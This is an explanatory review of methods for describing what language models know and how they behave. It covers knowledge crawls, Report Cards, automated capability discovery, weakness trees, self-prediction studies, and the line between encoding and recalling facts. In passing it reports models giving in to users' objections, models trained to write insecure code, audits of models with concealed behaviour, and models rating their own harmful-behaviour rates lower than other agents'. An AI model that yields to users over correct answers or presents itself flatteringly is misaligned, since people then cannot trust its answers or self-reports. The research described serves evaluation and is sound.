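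Let *n*<sub>1</sub> be the number of theorems that occurred once, *n*<sub>2</sub> the number that occurred twice, and so on. The number of new theorems in a second batch of requests as large as the first is then roughly

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \dots$$

If 300 theorems occurred once, 120 twice, 50 three times, 20 four times and none more often, a second batch of the same size should add about 300 − 120 + 50 − 20 = 210 new theorems. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version of this formula to estimate what 100 times as many requests would add, because the plain formula is very unstable when extrapolated that far.

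When asked for theorems, ChatGPT-4o named 702 of the estimated 1,189 that the request could eventually draw from it, or 59%. The share was 84% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 19% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For diseases, the share ranged from 23% to 100%. All of these models are now out of date.

The totals are doubtful measures of knowledge. A Llama model with three billion parameters had a higher estimate than ChatGPT-4o, at 1,331 theorems, which seems more likely to reflect more varied answers than greater knowledge. The method also predicts only what repeating the same request would produce. Asking separately about theorems in geometry, number theory and other fields could uncover many that the estimate leaves out, much as asking about subtopics did for Yang and colleagues.

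### Changing the starting point, the language or the model

Giordano and Razniewski then varied one setting of the Babylon crawl at a time. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the number of entities as a percentage of the mean. "Overlap" is the ratio used for the ten unchanged crawls, and "close matches" also counts nearly identical names.

| What varied | Crawls that ended | Spread | Overlap | Close matches |
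|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 12% | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 10 of 10 | 10% | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature (1 instead of 0) | 10 of 10 | 8% | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 3 of 6 models | 43% | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 7 of 10 | 90% | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Starting the crawl from the Akkadian language or the Hanging Gardens instead of Hammurabi, or raising the temperature, made no more difference than running the same crawl again. Giordano and Razniewski call the method highly robust to both changes, which is fair, but two unchanged crawls already differ a good deal.

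Language had by far the largest effect. The Turkish crawl ended with 412 entities and the Russian one with 6,016. The overlap figures come from machine translations into English, and inconsistent translation of names must explain part of the low score, but it can't explain the difference in size. A statement such as "GPT-4.1-mini knows about 1,700 entities connected with Babylon" therefore applies only to prompts in English.

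Differences between models are less of a problem, because different models may well know different things. The row for models also covers only the three whose crawls ended. Saeed and Razniewski found much less agreement when they had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each write 120,000 encyclopedia articles, starting from Vannevar Bush. Only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, which they take as a sign of real differences in knowledge.

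That conclusion is too strong, because all three comparisons used crawls that stopped early. DeepSeek's crawl had queued 396,000 subjects by the time it had written 120,000 articles. Two models could know the same subjects but reach them in a different order. The shared subjects also make up 7.3% of all the subjects combined, but 17% of one model's articles.

### Crawls that never end

A single long crawl can fail to end. Giordano and Razniewski stopped the Italian, German and French crawls of GPT-4.1-mini after 96 hours, while a crawl in English took about three hours. The model kept producing new names for the same things, and the program treated each name as a new entity. For example, the model produced the Italian for "government of Elam" and then for "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

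Two crawls each of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, a European open model, also did not finish. Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million triples before the researchers stopped it, over 200 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini, most of them invented. It made up identification numbers in the style of Wikidata and strayed off topic to Iraq's central bank. Teuken kept repeating the last syllable of a king's name, and each version became another entity to ask about. The size of an unfinished crawl may therefore reflect such loops more than the model's knowledge.

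Whether a crawl ends depends on more than the topic and the language. When Giordano and colleagues crawled Babylon again in 2026, German and Italian crawls of Llama 3.3 70B both ended within three hours. But a crawl of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was still running at the six-hour limit, although the model's two earlier crawls had ended after about an hour. The model gave about 24 triples per entity, up from 6 in the earlier crawls. The reason for the change is unclear, but a crawl of the same model on the same topic may end in one study and not in another.

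A large, general crawl passes through thousands of topics, and Giordano and Razniewski point out that a single topic on which the model tends to produce fabricated content could keep the crawl running forever. This risk justifies stopping a crawl at some point, as Hu and colleagues did.

### What survives a second run

Averages over many entities are the most stable part of a description. When Giordano and Razniewski repeated the test in *Beyond Questions* five times, Gemini 3 Flash's share of the reference facts varied by about one percentage point. The size of a crawl on a narrow topic is also fairly stable if the model, language and prompt stay the same.

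Well-known subjects also tend to reappear across crawls. In the Babylon crawls, 72.3% of the most popular entities had a close match in another crawl, compared with 48.7% of entities missing from Wikidata. Crawling is therefore less repeatable for obscure subjects, which are the main reason to crawl a model instead of using a fixed list of questions.

Repeating a crawl and keeping only what recurs makes the results more consistent. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the entities common to three Babylon crawls with those common to three others, close matches rose from 58.3% to 75%. For their published knowledge bases, they kept only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten crawls, which left 12,738 for Babylon. This removes much of the chance variation, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and they did not check whether the remaining triples were true.

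Merging different names for the same entity is a less reliable remedy. Giordano and colleagues ran each of their 2026 crawls three times. Merging reduced the spread in the number of entities across runs from 14% to 3% for Babylon but increased it from 11% to 20% for *The Big Bang Theory*.

These results suggest that a single large crawl is more reliable for overall proportions than for individual entries. The share of Americans among the people in GPT-4.1's crawl would probably be much the same in a second crawl with the same English prompts, because it is an average over many thousands of entries. A particular triple about a minor novelist might well be missing from the second crawl, and so might the novelist. Repeating the crawl would not correct errors that come from the method itself, such as the effect of using English, because every run would have them.

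## How can a model's behaviour be summarised in words?

Researchers describe a model's abilities and tendencies by having a second language model read many of the model's answers and summarise them in a page or so. Such a summary can record that a model is bad at combinatorics or gives in when a user disagrees, which triples can't. Anyone can read the summary, but its claims are harder to check than triples because they are vaguer.

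### Report Cards

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) developed an early and fairly complete method. For each topic, such as high-school physics, they collected 40 answers from the model under study and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a summary, called a card, in five rounds. In each round, Claude read eight questions with the model's answers and wrote a short assessment. The program added this to the card from the earlier rounds, and when the text grew too long, Claude merged the old and new parts. A card could have up to 768 words under 12 headings. Writing the card from all 40 answers at once usually gave a worse result because the summary became too general.

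The card on Llama 3 8B's high-school mathematics states that the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts". A reader would therefore expect it to fail a question like this one, which Claude had not seen when it wrote the card: how many ways are there to choose three cards of different suits from a pack of 52? There are four ways to choose the suits and 13 cards in each suit, so the answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. Llama 3 8B multiplied 13 by 12 by 11 and answered 1,716. The card was right about the kind of mistake, but "struggles" could mean failing a third of such questions or nearly all of them.

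### Scoring the cards

Yang and colleagues wanted a card to be specific, faithful and interpretable, and they measured each of these separately.

A card is specific if it fits one model and not another. To measure this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the cards for two models and both models' answers to the same three questions, then asked it to match each card to the right answers. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the cards with two simpler methods. The first gave Llama a few of each model's earlier answers instead of a card. The second used only scores, and matched the model with the higher overall score to the set with more correct answers.

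| Topic | Report Card | Earlier answers | Score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Consenting to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the seven academic topics in the study, the cards beat the score rule by at most three percentage points, though the rule had an answer key and Llama had to judge for itself which answers were right. Much of the cards' success on these topics may still come from telling a strong model from a weak one, which a single number can do too. The result also depends on which model reads the cards. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 405B matched 70 to 84% of cases correctly, but Llama 3 8B was right less than half the time.

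A faithful card gives an accurate picture of the model's ability. The test for this uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with rating *R* has an expected score against an opponent of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R)/400}}$$

After each game the rating changes by 32(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two models both start at 1,200, *E* is one half and the winner moves up to 1,216.

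The researchers computed two ratings for each of 17 models. In the first, a model beat another when it answered a question correctly and the other didn't. In the second, a model judge read two models' cards and picked the better model. The two sets of ratings agreed more closely when the judge read cards than when it read sample answers. The cards also predicted the first set of ratings better than the models' general standing on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

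Eighteen volunteers judged the cards' interpretability by rating extracts for relevance, informativeness and clarity, and the average scores were above 4 out of 5. But a language model had picked each extract to suit the question beside it, which must have raised the relevance score. The volunteers also saw only one answer at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a statement held in general.

*MADE* (2026), a system that writes diagnostic reports in several languages, has stricter criteria. Its raters see the underlying data and judge, among other things, whether every figure in a report comes from that data and whether the report flags claims with little support.

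### Style and ability

Suppose one model often starts its answers with "As an AI language model" and another never does. A card that mentions the phrase would let a reader match answers to models almost perfectly, even if the rest of the card were false. This probably explains why earlier answers worked better than the cards on the questions about values, where models often used such phrases.

Yang and colleagues removed style from the answers to academic questions by having GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase them. For the questions about values, they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final choice, A or B. After these changes, the cards gave the best results, while the method based on earlier answers lost much more of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the cards contain more than style.

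The cards could still be wrong about particular skills. The Elo test would detect a card that describes a weak model as strong, but perhaps not one that gets the details wrong. If a model is good at algebra and poor at geometry, and its card swaps the two, the judge still reads about one strength and one weakness and may well give the model the right rating.

Researchers can catch that mistake by using the card to predict which new questions the model will get wrong. An explanation's simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs from it. A language model is a convenient reader, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that model readers can bypass an explanation by working out the answer themselves. A fair test would therefore also measure how well the reader predicts without the card, or with a card about another model. Researchers can also plant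 weaknesses in the model and then check whether they appear in the summary.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Report Cards describe topics that a person has chosen, so they have the same availability bias as a fixed question set. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a model choose the topics instead. They call this model the scientist and the model it tests the subject.

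The scientist sees some of the tasks invented so far and proposes a new one as a short computer program, with instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answer. Tasks with a single correct answer are checked automatically, and a model judge scores the others. The scientist compares each proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject then attempts the task several times, and the method records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if the subject consistently fails.

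With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about $0.10 each. The program sorted them into 25 groups, such as puzzles, programming and legal texts. Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The automatic scores were slightly too generous, and they were less reliable on very difficult tasks.

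Some of the failures are surprising. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when asked to build a cipher by assigning each letter to one of ten given colour words, it used animals instead, with "dog" for A and "cat" for B.

Another reported failure is doubtful. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a case-sensitive program would give the same answer. Someone who read a summary that mentioned only the failure would not know this.

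To write the final report, the scientist picks out surprising successes and failures in each group, explains what they have in common, and combines the explanations into an overview. The human raters checked the tasks and the scores but not the report's sentences. Lu and colleagues still recommend some manual review and want the method to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them.

The report also depends on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many of these tasks were more unusual, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. Neither list is complete. After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as the scientist, about one in five proposals still counted as new.

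### Finding weaknesses with a tree

A benchmark score can hide large differences between skills. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds such differences by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree.

A language model first writes a phrase describing the ability that each question requires. The program turns the phrases into embeddings, divides them into groups of similar phrases, and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions, which produces a tree. The language model then works from the bottom of the tree to the top, describing each group by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups within it.

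To count a group of questions as a weakness, the model's accuracy on it must be significantly below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the model gets 20 out of 40 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would do that badly only 0.6% of the time, so the result is significant. With five out of ten, the probability is 15%, which is too high to draw a conclusion. Every large enough subgroup must also be weak. Otherwise the program searches further down the tree, because a model that does well in arithmetic and badly in abstract algebra isn't weak in algebra as a whole.

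The program runs this test on many groups without correcting for the number of tests. If 200 groups had a true accuracy of exactly 70%, up to about ten would look weak by chance at the usual 5% level. It is therefore important to check the weaknesses on new questions.

Zeng and colleagues tested written descriptions of a model's weaknesses. A language model reads a description, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", and picks out new questions that fit it. If the description is right, the model under study should do badly on those questions. Accuracy was lower on questions picked using descriptions from their method, EvalTree, than on questions picked using descriptions from two earlier methods.

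They also ran a test with planted weaknesses. They chose ten weaknesses and generated artificial results for an imaginary model that fails more often on the corresponding questions. They then checked how far the questions covered by each method's descriptions overlapped with the right ones. For most lengths of the list of weaknesses, EvalTree scored higher than the best result of either rival. This test would catch a summary that confuses algebra with geometry, since the researchers know the correct answer. (Audits of models with concealed behaviour use a similar idea, but train the secret into a real model.)

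A description can mislead even when the measurement behind it is correct. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked well below the small models Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B on a group of requests about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to those that refused. A reader who saw only the description would conclude that GPT-4 communicated less ethically than Alpaca, when the ranking showed nearly the opposite.

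### Methods from 2026

EvalTree groups questions by the ability they seem to require, which may not match the way a model actually succeeds and fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the models' results to build the tree. At each step a language model suggests several ways of dividing the questions without seeing how any model answered them, and the program keeps the division that best separates successes from failures. For a single model with accuracy *p*, the gain from dividing a group into parts is

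$$p(1-p) - \sum_k w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of questions in part *k* and *p<sub>k</sub>* the accuracy there. If a model gets 80% right overall, a division into halves with 95% and 65% has a gain of 0.16 − 0.1375 = 0.0225. A division into halves with 80% each has no gain. With several models, the program also favours divisions that bring out differences between them, and in either case it penalises very unequal parts.

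Chen and colleagues built trees from half the questions in four benchmarks and tested them on the other half. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% overall but almost 33 points less on the weak groups that TIDE identified. On EvalTree's weak groups, it scored about 22 points below its overall score.

They argue that EvalTree's weaknesses often fail to carry over to new questions, but their own results are more favourable to it. In 18 of 20 comparisons, EvalTree's weak groups were still below the model's average on the new questions, though the order of the weaknesses from most to least serious often changed. TIDE kept that order much better and found a larger drop in 19 of the 20 comparisons. For all five models, the groups TIDE found to be weak on MMLU were below average on a harder version of the test, and the reverse was also true.

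TIDE's most striking contrasts may rest on few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, which match seven and eight correct answers out of nine. GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse than GPT-5.2 at calculating with large numbers, which equals seven questions out of 17. The groups may have been larger, but if they were this small, picking the largest gap from many of them makes a chance result likely.

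*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions mainly by which models get them wrong. Saban, who works at the evaluation company Patronus AI, used 2,664 questions and 18 models. The method produced 25 groups from the questions that at least one leading model got wrong. To test the method, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of the missing model's answers to rank its weaknesses.

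With 50 questions, agreement with the true ranking (where 1 is perfect) was 0.81 when the questions were spread across the groups, 0.64 when they were spread across the original benchmarks, and 0.34 when they were random. The lead over the benchmarks is uncertain, because with 100 questions agreement fell to 0.74 for the groups, slightly below the 0.76 for the benchmarks.

Most of these groups mix questions from different benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming. GPT-5.4 names each group from five examples, and the test doesn't check the names. A group can therefore predict failures well even if its name is inaccurate.

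Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, search for failures by inventing new questions. The model that writes them can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. At each step the program either moves to a new topic or varies an earlier question, for example by changing a name. It chooses which question to build on by the score

$$\frac{e}{n} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

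where *n* is the number of variants of that question tried so far, *e* the number that the model failed, *N* the total for the set of questions it is choosing from, and *β* a constant. With *β* = 1 and *N* = 20, a question with six failures in ten variants scores about 1.15, and one with a single failure in two variants scores 1.72. The program therefore goes to the less explored question next.

A language model then describes what the failures in each group have in common. It also receives similar questions that the model under study got right, which helps it describe where the weakness ends. When the search started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the tests and GPT-4o-mini failed 65%. The program is designed to find questions that the models get wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

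### Asking a model to describe itself

These methods need dozens to thousands of answers from the model. Asking the model how it behaves would take far fewer, but ChatGPT did poorly when Ghosh and colleagues asked it about its stored facts.

The most encouraging results come from models that researchers trained to behave in a particular way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, and the models could then name it themselves. For instance, a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

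In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, training only a tiny addition to a single layer. A model that had learned to choose risky lotteries described itself correctly in all of its answers, and one that had learned to write insecure code did so in 85%. The third experiment was a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word. Afterwards the model identified the word in 66% of answers when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

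Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the model's internal states had nearly the same effect as the training. So whatever makes the model choose risky lotteries may also make it answer "risk" when a prompt asks whether it prefers risk or safety, even if the model has no knowledge of its own choices.

That explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained GPT-4o to make decisions using random weights for different attributes, and the model could then report the weights accurately. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests they have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

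*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether models can describe tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into them for the experiment. It uses nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 models, counting three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) twice, with and without reasoning. One test measures, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are useless.

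| Who makes the prediction | From a description of the situation | From the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well. The other models' measured behaviour predicted it better than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject, so its answers didn't help identify the subjects where it did.

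Self-prediction was weak both where models behaved alike and where they differed. In the test of academic ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so there was little for models to know about themselves. But in some of the tests with tools and company policies the share was as high as 97%, so similarity between models doesn't explain the weak self-prediction there. Overall, when models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted.

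Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

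These failures are compatible with the earlier successes. A model trained to prefer risk has one strong tendency that a single word can describe, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how behaviour varies across situations. They suggest that a model may have access to what it would do with one prompt, because it computes that while processing the prompt, but that it never computes its average behaviour over many prompts. When direct testing is impossible, they recommend asking the model about a capable AI agent in general, which is about as accurate as asking it about itself and removes much of the flattery.

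## When a model cannot answer, is the fact missing or only hard to recall?

A model may fail to state a fact because training never stored it in the parameters, or because the question fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues compare the first case to empty shelves and the second to lost keys. More training data or a larger model might supply a missing fact, while a better question might be enough to retrieve a stored one. A global explanation that counts both cases as missing knowledge will leave out facts that another prompt could have retrieved.

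### Testing storage and recall separately

Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-5's parameters, so Calderon and colleagues tested whether a fact was encoded by recreating the conditions in which the model probably learned it. They took a passage from Wikipedia and cut it off just before the answer. For example, the passage about Oasis stops just before the name of the club where the band played its first gig.

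| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The passage, up to the missing name | The Boardwalk club |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question | The Boardwalk club |
| Direct question (two wordings) | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | The Boardwalk club |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | The same question about the band that played there | Oasis |

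The second test is useful because chat models don't always continue a passage in the expected way. Let *P* be the two tests with the passage, with *g*(*q*) again the share of correct answers among those the judge could grade. The model encodes the fact if

$$\max_{q \in P} g(q) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

To count as known, the fact still needs a grade above one half on all four questions without the passage.

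A model encodes the fact without knowing it if it completes the passage correctly in seven of eight attempts and does well on both direct questions, but names the wrong band in five of its eight answers to one reverse question.

The model then answers the four questions again with reasoning, writing intermediate text before each answer. Calderon and colleagues never allow reasoning in the passage tests, because a model might work out the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

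Each fact falls into one of five profiles, based on the results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
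| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% and 98% of the 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, they encode but fail to recall 34% and 26% of the 2,150 facts (the sum of the second and third rows). Smaller models encode fewer facts. In Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, encoding failures fell from 85% for the smallest model to 23% for the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the largest model had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall.

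With reasoning, GPT-5 recovered 64% of the facts that it encoded but could not recall directly (21.5 out of 33.7). For models trained to reason, this share was generally between 40% and 65%, compared with less than 20% for facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. That seems likely for questions like the one about Oasis, which involve a single fact and require little inference.

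### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models usually do worse on obscure subjects. In GPT-5, most of this difficulty appeared in recall, though researchers have often taken it as a sign that models never stored the facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 encoded 90.7% of the rare facts and 98.4% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 52.9% of the rare ones and 77.8% of the popular ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 25 points to 14.5.

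Reversed questions follow a similar pattern. Earlier researchers found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a problem called the reversal curse. GPT-5 scored nine points lower on reverse questions than on forward ones, but only two points lower when it used reasoning. When it chose from four options, it scored higher on reverse questions (90.7%) than on forward ones (86.0%). Calderon and colleagues infer that the model has stored the link in both directions and only has trouble recalling it in reverse.

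The multiple-choice result may overstate this, because some reverse questions contain extra clues. One example asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. A model can rule it out without knowing anything about the bassist. Another asks which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered at a certain festival. The director's name is there because several films could have premiered at the festival, but her name alone may be enough to identify the film.

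### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. This alone would create a gap. Imagine a model that has the same chance of passing every test, with or without the passage, and whose results on different tests are independent:

| Chance of passing each test | Facts encoded | Facts known |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 81% |
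| 90% | 99.0% | 66% |
| 85% | 97.8% | 52% |

When the chance is set to 90%, this imaginary model resembles GPT-5, which encoded 95% of the facts and knew 62% without reasoning, even though the passage doesn't help the imaginary model. The first and last rows also differ little in encoding but a lot in recall, as popular and rare facts do. A real model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the real effect must be smaller.

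A rough check using the published results shows that GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of the facts it encodes when only the direct questions count, compared with 35% when all four count. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 13% and 26%. Excluding the reverse questions therefore cuts the failure rate by about half. The remaining rate is still substantial, though some of it may arise because the model has to succeed with both wordings.

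When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from one half to as much as 0.99, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and reasoning still recovered more than a tenth of all facts. Reverse questions also remained harder when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the pass mark, but the researchers kept the rule of one success against four in all of them.

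The paper defends the rule by arguing that one success is enough to show a fact is stored, whereas knowing it shouldn't depend on how the question is asked. This is reasonable, but it means that "recall failure" includes facts that a model gets right on three of the four questions. The effect of reasoning is more secure, because the model has to pass the same four questions with and without it.

Some failures may also come from faulty questions. The researchers examined 50 facts that three of four leading models got wrong and found three errors in the test material.

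### Could the passage give the answer away?

If a model can guess the missing words from the passage, the test will count a fact as encoded even if the model never stored it. A missing fact would then look like one that is only hard to recall.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this when building the test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose answers that a reader couldn't easily guess from the preceding text, then check its choices with three further prompts. Only 36% of about 33,700 candidates passed. The smallest Gemma model encoded just 14% of the final set, so a weak model clearly can't guess most of the answers from the passages.

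A strong model also guesses better, however. It may know which Manchester clubs booked new bands in 1991, and it may be able to use that knowledge without writing out its reasoning. A good control would give the model similar passages about events after its training cutoff, where it could succeed only by guessing. Calderon and colleagues do not report such a test, so the 95 to 98% may be somewhat too high.

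The figure also applies only to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Many entities in a crawl have no Wikipedia article, so GPT-5 may not have stored 95% of the facts a crawl might cover.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a model recall even a simple fact, such as the year someone received an award, though it is not obvious why it should be needed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They asked 2,000 factual questions, mostly simple ones, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. With reasoning on, the models found the correct answer to more questions, whether they had one attempt or a hundred.

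The result for a hundred attempts could partly reflect more varied guessing, since a model that names a different year each time will eventually name the right one. Calderon and colleagues tested this with their own data and found that reasoning also made correct answers more consistent in most models trained to reason, which more varied guessing could not do. In the Gemma models, which only followed an instruction to think step by step, reasoning produced more occasional successes but less consistency.

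Gekhman and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. The model runs through all its layers again for each additional token, and later tokens can use the vectors from earlier ones. Even meaningless text might therefore let the model continue searching for the answer.

One experiment replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered, but on SimpleQA Verified the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

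The second mechanism, factual priming, depends on what the model writes. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king, switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length.

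They repeated this for the whole test by having a language model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and remove any statement that gave the answer. The remaining facts helped more than filler did and recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts. But the filter removed only statements linking the answer to the question. The answer's name could still appear in the remaining facts, which would make the task a little more like multiple choice.

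In a later comparison, ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the two sets, only slightly above the results with filler. Extra computation therefore seems to provide most of the gain when the model gives a single answer. The related facts appear to matter more for answers that the model finds only after many attempts.

### When the intermediate facts are false

Generating related facts before answering can also lead a model to a wrong answer if some of those facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine and a model judge to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the intermediate facts were true, but in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

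Much of this difference may come from the questions, because a hard question is likely to produce both false intermediate facts and a wrong answer. The researchers therefore compared true and false reasoning about the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate with true ones and fitted lines, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so a gap remained, but it seems much smaller than in the overall figures.

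Even this comparison does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. On some attempts the model may start from a poor guess about the subject and then get both the facts and the answer wrong. Planting a false fact in otherwise sound reasoning would be a more direct test.

In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts had passed the check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The selection relied on a search engine, so the higher scores don't measure what the model could have done alone.

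### Training a model to recall what it rarely says

Further training can improve recall without any reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They trained three open models from 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters each, to answer factual questions directly. The model gave five answers to a question, and each answer *i* received a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if a model judge accepted it and 0 otherwise. The training then adjusted the model according to

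$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the five answers and *s* their standard deviation. If one answer is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The correct answer gets a value of 2, which makes it more probable, and each wrong answer gets −0.5, which makes it less probable. If all five are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce.

Reinforcing a correct guess could teach the model a new fact, so the researchers removed any test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo 2 7B, and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved by 15 points.

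To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues looked at test questions that the models got wrong before training. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model and counted how often the correct one appeared. The trained model correctly answered about 52% of the questions for which the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of those for which it had appeared at least 65 times. Even when the correct answer had never appeared, the trained models got 6 to 13% of the questions right.

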